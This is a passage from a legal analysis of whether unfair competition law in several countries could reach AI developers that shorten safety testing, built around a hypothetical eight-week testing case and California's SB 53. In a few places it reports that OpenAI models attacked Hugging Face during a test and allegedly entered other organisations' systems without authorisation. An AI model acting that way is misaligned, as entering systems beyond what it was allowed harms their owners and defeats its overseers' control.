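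German judges have also been unwilling to protect a whole industry from a cheaper way of doing business. In 2003 the BGH refused to ban a free, advertising-funded newspaper in Cologne, although publishers of paid newspapers feared losing sales. A developer would cite that decision to defend a faster launch. The rival could reply that users can't see whether a model is safe the way readers can see what they are getting in a free newspaper.

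Deception is easier to prove. Section 5 covers false statements about the results or important features of product tests. It protects "other market participants" as well as consumers, so it would cover the insurer in the eight-week case, whom the EU's consumer rules do not protect.

### China

Article 2 of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law requires businesses to act fairly and in good faith, and to obey the law and business ethics. The revision that took effect in October 2025 added a duty to compete fairly. The article defines unfair competition as conduct that breaks this law, disrupts the order of market competition and harms other businesses or consumers. A business can violate the article without having market power. Courts apply Article 2 mainly in lawsuits between companies, while market regulators enforce the law's bans on specific practices, which carry fines.

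China's Supreme People's Court limited the use of Article 2 in a case about kelp exports to Japan. An employee who had managed the exports for one company left, and his new firm won the export quota. The court held that Article 2 applies only if no specific provision covers the conduct, a competitor has suffered real harm, and the conduct is improper because it violates good faith and recognised business ethics. It ruled against the former employer, reasoning that no one owns a business opportunity in advance and that other firms are free to compete for it.

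In 2022 the court explained how judges should identify business ethics. They start from the standards that people in a particular trade generally recognise, then consider the company's state of mind, the choices of its trading partners, and the effect on consumers, market order and the public interest. They may also consult technical standards and industry codes.

Chinese judges have applied Article 2 to a dispute over an AI model. Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, trained a model that turned users' faces into comic-book characters. The company behind the camera app B612 later offered a very similar effect. After comparing the two models' structure and parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), the judges concluded that the company had copied Douyin's model. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld the finding of unfair competition in 2025.

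That decision shows that Article 2 can cover conduct its drafters could not have foreseen in 1993. It gives much weaker support to a claim against a developer that skips its own tests, because the judges protected Douyin's investment in building its model, and skipping tests takes nothing from a competitor.

### Japan and Korea

Article 19 of Japan's Antimonopoly Act forbids businesses, whether dominant or not, to use "unfair trade practices". Courts can apply the phrase only to practices that the Act names or the Japan Fair Trade Commission (JFTC) designates. The Act names five, including selling below cost and abusing a stronger bargaining position. The JFTC can designate others if they tend to impede fair competition and belong to one of six categories in the Act. Its general list has fifteen entries and applies to every industry, while special lists cover a few trades, such as newspapers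 and large retailers. The JFTC orders offenders to stop, and since 2001 injured businesses have also been able to seek a court order.

A lift maintenance company affiliated with Toshiba would sell replacement parts only if it also fitted them, which shut out independent repairers. The company said safety required this. In 1993 the Osaka High Court accepted that safety could matter in deciding whether a practice was unfair, but found that it did not justify the condition. Japanese judges can therefore weigh safety under the list of unfair practices, although in this case safety was the accused company's defence.

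Korea has a similar system. Article 45 of its Monopoly Regulation and Fair Trade Act bans several kinds of conduct likely to impede fair trade, including unfairly luring a competitor's customers. A presidential decree describes the banned conduct in more detail. The Korea Fair Trade Commission can enforce the ban without proving dominance. In 2024 it fined the online retailer Coupang about 163 billion won for pushing its own products up its search rankings and having employees review them. Coupang denied wrongdoing and went to court.

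In the Coupang case, shoppers relied on rankings and reviews because they could not examine every product themselves, and the commission treated distorting those signals as a way of taking customers from other sellers. An AI developer that publishes selective safety test results would distort a similar signal.

### Dominant companies in the European Union

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans companies from abusing a dominant position. Its examples of abuse include imposing "unfair trading conditions" and limiting technical development to consumers' disadvantage. The European Commission, national competition authorities and courts apply it.

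Courts judge trading conditions partly by whether they go further than the company's legitimate purpose requires. In a 1974 case about SABAM, a Belgian society that collected royalties for authors, the EU's Court of Justice said that a dominant society could abuse its position by imposing obligations on its members that were not absolutely necessary for its work. If a dominant AI developer made customers bear every loss caused by its model and refused to show them any test results, an authority could ask whether the business needed both terms.

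Meta v Bundeskartellamt shows how a rule from another area of law can support such a case. In 2019 the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, ordered Facebook to stop combining users' data from different services without their voluntary consent. It relied on Germany's ban on abuse of dominance and argued that Facebook's terms also violated EU data protection law. Meta, Facebook's owner, objected that a competition authority had no authority to enforce privacy rules.

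The Court of Justice disagreed in 2023. It held that a competition authority may consider data protection law if it needs to in order to decide whether a company has abused its position. A violation of that law can be "a vital clue" that the company did not compete by normal methods. But the authority must cooperate with the data protection regulators and may not contradict their decisions.

An authority could use the same reasoning if a dominant developer broke a statute that requires safety tests. The breach would be evidence of abuse but would not prove it alone. Breaking a voluntary safety framework would be weaker evidence, because no legislature has decided that the promised tests are necessary.

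### Worse safety as worse quality

Competition authorities look at quality as well as price. The European Commission's 2024 guidance on defining markets includes security and privacy among the qualities on which companies compete. A model that is more likely to leak policyholders' records or give dangerous advice is a worse product at the same price.

Suppose the insurer pays 100 million dollars for a model. It expects to lose 2 million through the model's faults if the model was fully tested, and 9 million if most tests were skipped. Skipping the tests therefore raises the model's real cost from 102 to 109 million, or about 7 percent, although the contract price is unchanged. Authorities defining a market often ask whether customers would switch after a price rise of 5 to 10 percent, so a hidden increase of this size is large enough to matter.

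The calculation includes only losses the insurer would bear. If a stranger uses the model to attack a hospital, the model may be just as useful to the insurer as before, so calling that danger "poor quality" goes beyond the usual meaning of "quality".

Linking reduced testing to dominance is also a problem. Authorities worry that a dominant company will let quality fall because its customers have nowhere else to go, but in the eight-week case the developer tested less because it had a strong competitor. A company without one could have waited. German courts disagreed about a similar issue in the Facebook case. In 2019 a Düsseldorf court doubted that dominance had made Facebook's data terms possible, but in 2020 the BGH accepted a looser connection because users who wanted a less intrusive service had no real alternative. An authority would need to show something comparable for AI, for example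 that customers asked for test results and had to accept a refusal.

### Whether any AI developer is dominant

A company is dominant under EU law if it can act to a large extent independently of its competitors and customers. Courts normally presume dominance if the company's market share is 50 percent or more, but they also consider how long it has held that share and how easily competitors could take it.

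In 2026 the lead in capability has passed from one developer to another every few weeks. This is strong evidence against dominance in sales to large businesses, which can compare models and divide work between suppliers. A 2013 EU judgment on Microsoft's purchase of Skype supports that view. The combined company had 80 to 90 percent of one part of the market for consumer video calls, but because the sector was new and was growing and innovating quickly, the court did not think this share showed market power.

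However, a developer could be dominant among consumers without ever having the most capable model, because people may stay with a chatbot that remembers their earlier conversations even when another scores better on tests. OpenAI is the most plausible candidate, since it reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025, but that figure is not a market share. An authority would also have to decide whether search engines and office software with built-in AI belong to the same market.

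Lianos argues in *Synthetic futures and competition law* that authorities should act earlier when a new technology threatens serious or irreversible harm, even if nobody can yet calculate its probability. He points out that critics have blamed them for intervening in digital markets only after one company had won. He is mainly concerned with threats to competition, but the argument is attractive for AI safety, where the probability of a hidden fault is equally hard to estimate. Precaution could justify accepting less certain evidence of harm, but Article 102 would still require dominance. In the eight-week case, a rival with a similar model was ready to take the same customer, so Article 102 would almost certainly not apply.

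### The eight-week case in China and Japan

Suppose the insurer is Chinese, the developer said nothing false, and the rival sues under Article 2. No specific provision covers undisclosed under-testing, so the rival meets the first condition from the kelp case. The rival also lost a real contract. But the developer would answer that nobody was entitled to the contract and that the insurer freely chose the earlier product.

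The case would then depend on business ethics. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments organised by an industry association, which included having testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. A judge could treat the commitments as evidence of what the trade considers proper, but they do not set how many weeks the testing must last. A developer that dropped such tests altogether would therefore have a weaker defence than one that shortened them. Internal messages showing that managers knew the tests mattered and skipped them to win the insurer's business would weaken it further. The judge could also consider the danger to strangers, because the 2022 guidance mentions the public interest. The rival would have a respectable argument, but it is more likely to lose because the court tolerated hard competition in the kelp case.

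In Japan, the JFTC would have to find an entry on its general list that fits. One entry bans luring a competitor's customers by making them believe a product is much better than it is. That entry would fit well if the developer let the insurer think it had completed the planned eight weeks of testing, and the missing tests were important.

Nothing on the list clearly covers a developer that misled nobody. Offering the customer a product sooner is ordinary competition, not the interference with a competitor's transactions that another entry bans, and the developer did not sell below cost. The JFTC could try to designate a new practice for frontier AI under the statutory category of unjustly attracting competitors' customers, but it would first have to consult companies in the industry and hold a public hearing. The developer would also keep the contract it had already won with the insurer.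 A developer that automated every test would be safe in Japan if it explained the change, and would have a strong defence in China.

### An open clause or a list

Every country and region in Senftleben's survey combines a broad rule with more specific ones, so drafters are choosing how much to leave to each kind of rule.

A list of banned practices tells companies in advance what they may not do, and it can make cases simpler. Germany has a list of practices towards consumers that are always illegal. Beater (2025), in *Wettbewerbsrecht*, explains that a court applying it need only check the listed conditions, without separately asking whether the practice was unfair. An AI developer could be more certain of what was forbidden if a list banned claiming an outside review that never took place than if the law only imposed a general duty to be honest.

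Specific rules can also require a lot of evidence. Taylor Wessing's *More transparency for sustainable purchasing decisions* (2026) describes German rules on environmental advertising that took effect on 27 September 2026. Under the Bundestag's *Drittes Gesetz zur Änderung des Gesetzes gegen den unlauteren Wettbewerb* (2026), a company that makes promises to consumers about its future environmental performance needs a detailed public plan with measurable targets and deadlines. An independent expert must check progress regularly, and consumers must be able to see the findings. Under a similar rule for promises about AI safety, a court would only have to check whether the plan and the reviews exist.

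But those rules implement an EU directive adopted in February 2024, almost 31 months before they took effect, and frontier developers release several generations of models in that time. A company can also stay just outside the wording of a list, and a rule about promises doesn't cover a developer that makes none. At the international level, *Article 10bis of the Paris Convention as the common denominator* raises the question of whether the treaty's list needs new entries, since its three examples predate computational advertising and disputes over data.

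An open clause lets courts act without waiting for a specific rule, as in the Douyin case on copied models. However, the first company a court judges under the clause learns the standard only after it has acted. That is easier to accept when the remedy is an order to stop than when it is a large fine. The clause also works better for conduct that most of the industry already condemns, such as copying, than for the length of safety tests, on which experts disagree.

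Chinese courts spent years using the general clause in Article 2 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law to decide when one company could take data from another's website or app. The law's 2025 revision then added a specific ban on obtaining a competitor's data by fraud, coercion or getting around technical protections. Legislators could write that ban because they had those court decisions to work from. No country yet has a comparable set of decisions on AI safety testing.

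## Breaking a safety law as unfair competition

A court applying a general clause has to decide for itself how much testing is enough. Its job is easier if a legislature has already set the standard. In a breach-of-law claim, a company argues that a competitor broke another statute, such as one on product safety or data protection, and competed unfairly by doing so.

The FTC is reluctant to treat savings from breaking general laws as a method of competition. Courts in Germany, France and California are more willing to hear such claims, though they differ on which statutes count and what the injured competitor can recover.

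### Germany's three conditions

Under section 3a of Germany's *Act against Unfair Competition* (2010), a company acts unfairly if:

1. it violates a statutory provision;
2. the provision is also intended to regulate market conduct in the interest of market participants; and
3. the violation is capable of appreciably harming consumers, competitors or other market participants.

The condition about market conduct excludes many statutes. A factory that exceeds its emission limits can make goods more cheaply, but the limits protect its neighbours, not its customers. In 2000 the BGH refused to let a competitor sue over such a breach. Rules on the safety of the goods themselves usually meet the condition.

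The Bundesgerichtshof (BGH) explained the distinction again in *Arzneimittelbestelldaten II* (2025). A provision regulates market conduct if it protects an interest that people put at stake by taking part in the market, either when they sign a contract or when they use what they bought. Protecting market participants must be one of the provision's purposes, not just a side effect, but legislators need not have written it to stop companies from influencing buyers unfairly.

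The requirement of appreciable harm rules out lawsuits over trivial breaches. A breach meets this requirement if, for example, it affects consumers' ability to make a free and informed decision.

### A pharmacist sues over customers' data

The 2025 judgment ended a long dispute, known as Lindenapotheke, between two German pharmacists. In 2017 one of them was selling medicines through Amazon. Customers had to enter their name, address and the medicine they wanted, but had no way to give explicit consent to the use of this information. The other pharmacist sued to stop the sales until customers could give that consent.

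He won in two lower courts, which treated the sales as a violation of unfair competition law (Fratini 2024). The BGH then asked the EU's Court of Justice whether a competitor could bring such a case. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has its own regulators and gives remedies to people whose data a company misuses, so a competitor might not be entitled to enforce it.

In October 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that member states may let businesses sue competitors over GDPR violations (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23*, 2024). According to LexBlog, the court found that EU legislators had not meant to harmonise every remedy for these violations, and that a competitor's injunction could be a particularly effective form of protection because it can prevent many violations at once.

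The BGH still had to decide whether the consent rule regulates market conduct. It held that judges must examine each provision of data protection law separately. It thus rejected the view of some German courts and scholars that this law protects only privacy and so never qualifies, as well as the view of others that all of it does. The consent rule qualified because people often exchange their data for online services, so the decision to hand it over is part of the decision to buy. The breach was appreciable because customers care how a pharmacy will use information about their health.

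The claimant got his injunction without proving that he had lost any sales. The BGH presumed from the one proven violation that the defendant might repeat it. According to Bird & Bird's *German Court Rules That Data Protection Breaches Can Be Prosecuted*, the BGH also allowed competition watchdogs to sue without a mandate from the person whose data is at issue.

### Whether a testing rule regulates market conduct

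A statute requiring developers to test whether a model gives dangerous advice or leaks customers' records would probably qualify under section 3a, because an insurer and its policyholders would encounter those faults while using a product the insurer had bought.

A duty to test whether a model could help criminals attack a power station is harder to classify. It mainly protects people who never bought the model, much as emission limits protect a factory's neighbours. The rival could answer that the rule need only be meant to protect customers among others, and that insurers use electricity too. The second point is weak, because an attack would harm insurers whether or not they had bought the model.

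In the pharmacists' case, the Bundesgerichtshof also relied on the GDPR's aim of letting data move freely within the EU's internal market. The EU's AI Act has a similar aim, and its definition of "systemic risk" mentions effects on the EU market. A claimant would cite these passages, but almost every EU regulation refers to the internal market. A court that examines each provision separately should therefore give more weight to the purpose of the testing duty.

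The rival's demand would also have to be specific. German courts generally reject a request for an injunction that only repeats the words of a statute, because the defendant cannot tell what it must stop doing. The pharmacist's request succeeded anyway because the two sides agreed on what had happened and disputed only its legal significance. A demand that a developer "adequately evaluate" its models would probably be too vague, as the FTC's order against LabMD was, so the rival would have to name the missing tests.

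If the rival succeeds, it can get an injunction, and compensation if the developer acted intentionally or negligently. Under the *Act against Unfair Competition*, it should normally send a written warning before suing, but it can seek a provisional injunction without separately proving urgency. It usually has six months to sue from when it knew, or should have known, the relevant facts. An association can demand that a company surrender its profits to the federal budget, but only if the company intentionally broke the law and profited at the expense of numerous buyers. The eight-week case would not qualify because it involves only one buyer, the insurer.

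### Measuring the saving in France

A competitor that loses a known contract can try to calculate its loss. The loss is much harder to calculate when a rival skips a costly legal requirement and sells a little more cheaply to thousands of customers. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, dealt with this problem in *Arrêt n° 174 FS-P+B+R+I* (2020), usually called Cristal de Paris.

Two crystal companies had premises on the same street in Lorraine. One employed eight crystal cutters. The other, Cristal de Paris, sold products cut in China and elsewhere but misled customers about where they came from and what they were made of. For 2013, it could show that it had employed only one cutter, for six months. The lower courts awarded its neighbour 300,000 euros, and Cristal de Paris objected that the courts had measured its saving instead of the neighbour's loss.

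The Cour de cassation upheld the award. French judges already presume that unfair competition causes some harm, though the claimant normally has to show how much. The court accepted that proving the amount can be impractical when a company copies a competitor's investment or ignores a regulation that costs money to follow. Judges may then start from what the wrongdoer unduly saved and adjust it for the volume of business affected at each company.

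The lower courts had compared the share of turnover that each company spent on cutters. Suppose a rival spends 5 million euros on tests that a statute requires and earns 50 million euros from sales of its model, so it spends 10 percent of sales on testing. A developer spends 1 million on sales of 100 million, or 1 percent. Multiplying the 9-percentage-point difference by the rival's sales gives an award of 4.5 million euros. The judgment does not include every step of the arithmetic, and using the developer's sales instead would double the award.

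This method works better for crystal than for AI models. A company that sells twice as many cut glasses needs about twice as many cutters, but testing a model costs roughly the same however many customers buy it. In the example, a developer that spent the full 5 million on testing would still spend only 5 percent of its sales, and the comparison would wrongly show a saving. A court should therefore start with the cost of the tests the developer skipped.

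An award equal to the saving may be too small to deter developers, even if the court measures the saving correctly. In the two-developer example, skipping tests that cost 5 million gained the developer 25 million, mostly through a better chance of winning the contract. After paying an award of 5 million, it would still be 20 million ahead. The rival would do better to claim for its lost chance, which French law also allows. Its chance of winning the 100 million contract fell from 50 to 20 percent, a loss of 30 million in expected revenue. A court would deduct any costs the rival avoided.

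Cristal de Paris had deceived its customers, so the court's remarks about companies that ignore regulations were part of its general reasoning. The remarks still describe corner-cutting closely, but only if a law required the tests, because the court was concerned with expenses that are "in principle" compulsory.

### How California borrows other laws

California's Unfair Competition Law covers business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and any one of these is enough. Under the "unlawful" prong, a plaintiff can treat a company's violation of another statute as unfair competition, even if that statute does not regulate market conduct.

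Plaintiffs can base an unfair competition claim on a statute even if that statute gives them no right to sue. In 2013 the California Supreme Court let bank customers rely on a federal statute about savings accounts, although Congress had repealed the right to sue under it. Competitors can bring such claims too. That same year, an appeals court allowed a lawyer to sue a company that had allegedly taken clients from him by practising law without a licence.

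If no statute forbids the conduct, a competitor can still sue under the "unfair" prong, but the California Supreme Court narrowed such claims in Cel-Tech (1999). Los Angeles Cellular, one of two licensed mobile networks in the city, sold phones below cost to attract customers to its service. Independent dealers that sold only phones could not make up such losses elsewhere, and they sued.

The court thought that earlier definitions of "unfair" were too vague to guide businesses. It held that a competitor who sues must show that the conduct threatens to become an antitrust violation, violates the policy or spirit of antitrust law, or otherwise significantly threatens or harms competition. It also created a safe harbour that stops plaintiffs from using the general law against conduct that the legislature has clearly permitted, or where another statute bars the claim. Conduct does not count as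 permitted merely because no law prohibits it.

The test in Cel-Tech applies only between competitors, so it does not bind the California Attorney General in his suit against OpenAI. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his complaint about "deficient safety procedures", which sounds like a claim of unfairness. IBTimes UK also reports an allegation that OpenAI's agents entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. California's computer crime law forbids unauthorised access, so that allegation could fit the unlawful limb even without an AI statute.

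### Who can sue in California, and for how much

Since a 2004 ballot measure, private plaintiffs can sue only if they lost money or property because of the unfair practice. If they win, they can obtain only an injunction and restitution, meaning the return of money or property that belonged to them.

Korea Supply Company lost a deal much like the one in the eight-week case. It stood to earn a commission of more than $30 million if South Korea bought a radar system from the manufacturer it represented, but South Korea chose a competing system whose seller had allegedly bribed officials. In 2003 the California Supreme Court held that Korea Supply could not recover the commission under the Unfair Competition Law because it had never owned that money.

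But the court let Korea Supply pursue a separate claim for interference with a prospective business relationship, which can bring damages. A plaintiff must show that it had a relationship likely to benefit it, and that the defendant disrupted that relationship through an independently unlawful act. A developer that breaks a safety statute to win a customer might meet that description.

In 2017, however, the court rejected a claim by paving companies that had lost public contracts to a competitor. The companies alleged that the competitor could bid less because it paid its workers below the legal minimum for such projects. The court reasoned that public authorities could turn down every bid, so no bidder had a sufficiently probable expectation of winning. A rival AI developer that had nearly finished negotiating with a private insurer would have a better argument.

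Public prosecutors can also seek civil penalties. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents it admitted to investigators. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both entities, the penalties would total $400,000. An order to change OpenAI's testing or surrender profits would matter far more to a company of OpenAI's size.

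### The complaint that these laws reach too far

Before 2004, people could sue under California's law without having lost anything. Some lawyers used it to accuse many garages and restaurants of minor regulatory violations, then offered to settle for less than a defence would cost. Voters approved the stricter rule on standing after businesses campaigned against such suits.

Germany has had similar trouble with warning letters, for which the sender can charge the recipient. The *Act against Unfair Competition* now requires courts to reject abusive claims, including those brought mainly to collect fees. Competitors also cannot recover the cost of warning letters about breaches of certain online information duties, or about data protection violations by businesses with fewer than 250 employees.

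Frontier developers can afford lawyers, so they have less reason to fear mass demands for small settlements. A more serious danger is that a developer could sue to delay a competitor's launch or to see its confidential test records. A regulator can give a company time to correct what seems an honest mistake, but a competitor has little reason to be that patient.

On the other hand, competitors understand the technology and notice each other's launches immediately, while a regulator may have few staff who can judge a model's tests. The criticism is strongest against the "unlawful" prong of California's law, which has no general exception for trivial breaches, while Germany's conditions address much of it.

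### AI safety duties that a rival might borrow

The table lists the main duties for frontier developers in three statutes. The EU duties listed apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes a model has if its training used more than a certain amount of computation. The strictest duties in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

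| Statute | Main safety duties | Applies from | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Suits by rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | Evaluate the model, including by trying to defeat its safeguards; reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | European Commission | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Undecided |
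| **SB 53** | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on new models and critical incidents | January 2026 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | None for the penalty; possibly an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law |
| **RAISE Act** | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report safety incidents | January 2027 | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No right to sue under the Act |

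The EU duty is the most useful to a rival because it requires actual testing. But the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, whereas the GDPR relies on national regulators and lets individuals sue. A developer sued by a rival in a German court would argue that the court was doing the Commission's job. The rival could answer that the exclusive power only determines which public authority enforces the rules, and that the Court of Justice welcomed competitors' injunctions as extra protection. Either reading is possible, and no court appears to have decided the point.

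In California, only the attorney general can recover SB 53's penalties, but that leaves room for a rival to seek an injunction. Legislators could have ruled out such suits expressly, as they did in the state's consumer privacy statute, which provides that nothing in it may serve as the basis for a private claim under another law. A court might still infer from SB 53 that legislators wanted a single enforcer, but the bank customers' case makes that inference harder to justify.

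New York has no general equivalent of California's unlawful limb that would let a rival base a claim on a violation of the RAISE Act. Illinois's consumer fraud statute lists other Acts whose knowing violation also counts as an unlawful practice. A rival would have to check whether legislators had added SB 315, the state's frontier AI safety measure, to that list. If they had not, the rival would have to prove that the conduct was itself deceptive or unfair.

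### The claim that OpenAI violated SB 53

SB 53 had been in effect for about five weeks when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that the release departed from OpenAI's own safety framework. Before SB 53, this would have been only a complaint about a broken promise, but a large developer that departs from its framework now breaks the law. The statute covers catastrophic risks, such as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of property damage (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

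OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, because it read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only for more autonomous models. But it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before the release.

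OpenAI's reading is possible, but a company that writes an ambiguous safety rule should not automatically benefit from the ambiguity, because SB 53 would then reward careless drafting. A judge could ask how a reasonable outside reader would have understood the framework on the day of the release.

According to Nolan, the model was part of OpenAI's effort to regain its lead in AI coding. A competitor could therefore argue that the missing safeguards helped OpenAI win customers. The competitor would have to prove that adding the safeguards would have delayed the launch or made the product less attractive, and that it lost money because they were missing.

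The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation into the release. In September, the California Department of Justice said in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with state laws more broadly. By then, the Hugging Face attack had prompted another dispute about OpenAI's framework. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Fortune (2026) that a model OpenAI was using internally appeared to have reached the framework's "critical" level for cybersecurity, at which he said the company must add safeguards before continuing development.

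### The eight-week case with and without a duty to test

If no statute applies, the rival has no breach to rely on. The developer broke its own published plan, but a plan is not a statutory provision under section 3a, and breaking it is not a violation of law that the rival could use under California's unlawful limb. The rival could try the Cel-Tech test, but one lost contract is poor evidence of significant harm to competition. The French method of measuring savings would not help much either, since no law required the developer to pay for the testing.

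Now suppose SB 53 covers the developer and the eight-week plan is part of its safety framework. Stopping after one week violates the statute, even though the legislature never chose a number of weeks. The rival lost money when the insurer signed with the developer, so the rival could ask a California court to order the remaining tests. It could not recover the lost contract's value under the Unfair Competition Law, but it could add a claim for interference with its relationship with the insurer.

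The developer could avoid breaking SB 53 by changing its framework before launch, which the law allows. A company has 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. The developer could change the framework to require one week of testing instead of eight, launch the next day, sign the contract and publish the change three weeks later. If the insurer had relied on the old plan, it might have a deception claim, but the developer could argue that it had followed the framework in force at launch. SB 53 also covers only catastrophic risks, so it would not require the developer to keep testing for errors in ordinary insurance work.

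The rival's case is strongest if a statute lists tests that every developer must complete before release. In Germany, the rival would have to show that the developer skipped a listed test and that the test is partly meant to protect customers. The insurer's decision to buy an untested model would be good evidence of appreciable harm. If the rival learned of the early launch soon enough, it could seek a provisional injunction before the insurer signed. Compensation would be harder to get, because the insurer might have chosen the developer anyway for its price or performance.

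Such a statute should specify which tests a developer must run, not how many weeks testing must take. A developer that automated all the tests and finished in one week would then comply with the law, and its rival would have no claim.

### When the law requires only a plan

The main weakness of the breach-of-law model is that a rival can base a claim only on rules that legislators have enacted. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a very low minimum standard, under which a company adopts a safety plan of its choice and communicates honestly about it, changing it as needed.

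Suppose one developer promises eight weeks of testing and completes six, while another promises one week and completes it. A rival could sue the first developer but not the second, which has obeyed the law, even though the first tested six times as long. Publishing testing plans still has some value, since customers can compare them and a company may be embarrassed to publish a poor one.

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that SB 53 had become weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. Its limits became obvious in July 2026. SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), and state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called that a mistake. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that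 OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state in August to strengthen it.

The EU's AI Act avoids much of this problem by requiring developers to evaluate models with methods that reflect the state of the art, a duty they cannot meet by publishing a modest plan. But it does not specify how long testing must last or which results should stop a release, and developers look to an EU code of practice for more detail. A court hearing a rival's claim would still need experts to explain what the state of the art was when the model launched.

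## Writing a definition that covers safety

A rival that sues over a breach of another statute can enforce only what that statute requires. A legislature could instead define cutting corners on safety as a form of unfair competition. It would have to decide which developers the definition covers, what conduct it forbids and what baseline judges should compare that conduct against. It would also have to say how the conduct must relate to competition, how large an effect it must have, which defences are available, who may sue and what sanction applies.

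### Which developers and what conduct

Anderljung and colleagues admitted in 2023 that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for regulators to use. They suggested starting with models that take a very large amount of computation to train. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) proposes covering every developer whose model took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶, a regulator would decide case by case, using criteria such as whether the model can plan on its own or was built for advanced cyber operations. The case-by-case approach comes from American banking regulation, where the Federal Reserve can apply stricter requirements to some medium-sized banks.

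A fixed computation threshold alone would soon be out of date, because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation. It would also distort competition, because a company just below the threshold could skip safety tests and take customers from a company just above it.

The definition should forbid skipping a test, running tests on an older, weaker model, and ignoring an alarming result. If it forbade only the first, which is the simplest to forbid, a developer could still do the other two. It should exclude honest mistakes, such as misreading an ambiguous result, because they don't save the developer any time.

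A rule that applies only when a company releases a model would miss some serious failures. For example, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer was involved. A drafter could extend the rule to models that a company uses only internally, but a claimant would then struggle to show that the company won any business by being careless.

### The link to competition

Under the FTC's 2022 statement, a cost advantage from breaking a general law is unlikely to be a method of competition. A drafter can address this by requiring proof that skipping a safety test led to an earlier launch or changed the product customers received.

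The effect on competition is harder to define. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that in August 2026 FTC chair Andrew Ferguson called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and cited their near-weekly releases as evidence that it was healthy. But developers would also release models more often if they were all competing to shorten their tests. A definition that required harm to the whole market might therefore never apply. Requiring only that the omission be likely to draw an appreciable amount of business from a competitor would cover the insurer's contract and still exclude trivial breaches.

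The definition seems to need two defences, one for a developer that replaces a test with a better one and another for a developer that acts quickly in an emergency. For example, if a model already on sale turns out to help people make weapons, the developer shouldn't have to wait eight weeks before releasing a corrected version.

A drafter could let competitors ask for an order while leaving fines to the regulator. The order should remove the developer's head start, which a small fine would not do.

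### Five possible baselines

**A statutory duty** gives developers the clearest warning and works best when the statute names the tests, but legislators have to agree on it first. The main federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, dates from July 2026. It would require companies training the most capable models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A rival could cite a failed or missing review, which would be stronger evidence than a broken plan.

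In September the bill's sponsor was still hoping for a committee hearing. The wider package would also override state laws on how developers build models, while leaving general consumer protection statutes in place. The override would last three years unless Congress renewed it. A rival in California might then still be able to use the state's Unfair Competition Law, but not to cite SB 53 as the law its competitor broke.

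**The developer's own published commitment** can serve as the standard without legislation, and the developer can hardly complain of being surprised by it. This standard also fits how the FTC now enforces the law. Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* describes the agency as having cut back on cases about what AI products can do while still pursuing false statements about them.

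This baseline rewards developers that promise little, and promises differ in more than the number of weeks. In Ayobami's comparison of the safety frameworks of early 2025, Meta required safeguards only once a model had every capability needed for a particular catastrophe, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic might act when it had some of them. Leaving the same model without safeguards could therefore break one company's framework but not another's.

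Enforcing promises may also discourage companies from making them. Suppose a developer plans eight weeks of testing but sees a 10 percent chance that it will stop early without a good excuse. If the penalty is $50 million, promising eight weeks costs the developer $5 million on average. Promising four weeks, with a 1 percent chance of failure, costs $0.5 million. The developer will publish the shorter promise unless the longer one earns at least $4.5 million more from customers.

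That is a strong objection to using promises as the only baseline. It is weaker if the law also requires every developer to do some tests, because a developer can't avoid those by promising less. Letting developers openly correct a promise before launch would also make promises less risky. Losing some ambitious promises may be acceptable, since a customer gains little from a promise that nobody can enforce.

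**Common practice among comparable developers** is a useful standard because it changes with the technology. If every leading developer tests whether its model can help make a biological weapon, a company that skips the test will struggle to claim that it didn't know better. But the standard fails when the whole industry cuts corners. Suppose a court allows any developer to test for 20 percent less time than the industry's median, which starts at eight weeks. If every developer uses the full allowance for each new model, the median falls to 6.4 weeks after one generation, 3.3 after four and less than one after ten, without any developer breaking the rule.

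The small number of frontier developers makes the problem worse. With five comparable companies, three can move the median by themselves. A legislature could fix the baseline at a given year's practice, but developers would then have to keep running tests that no longer detect anything.

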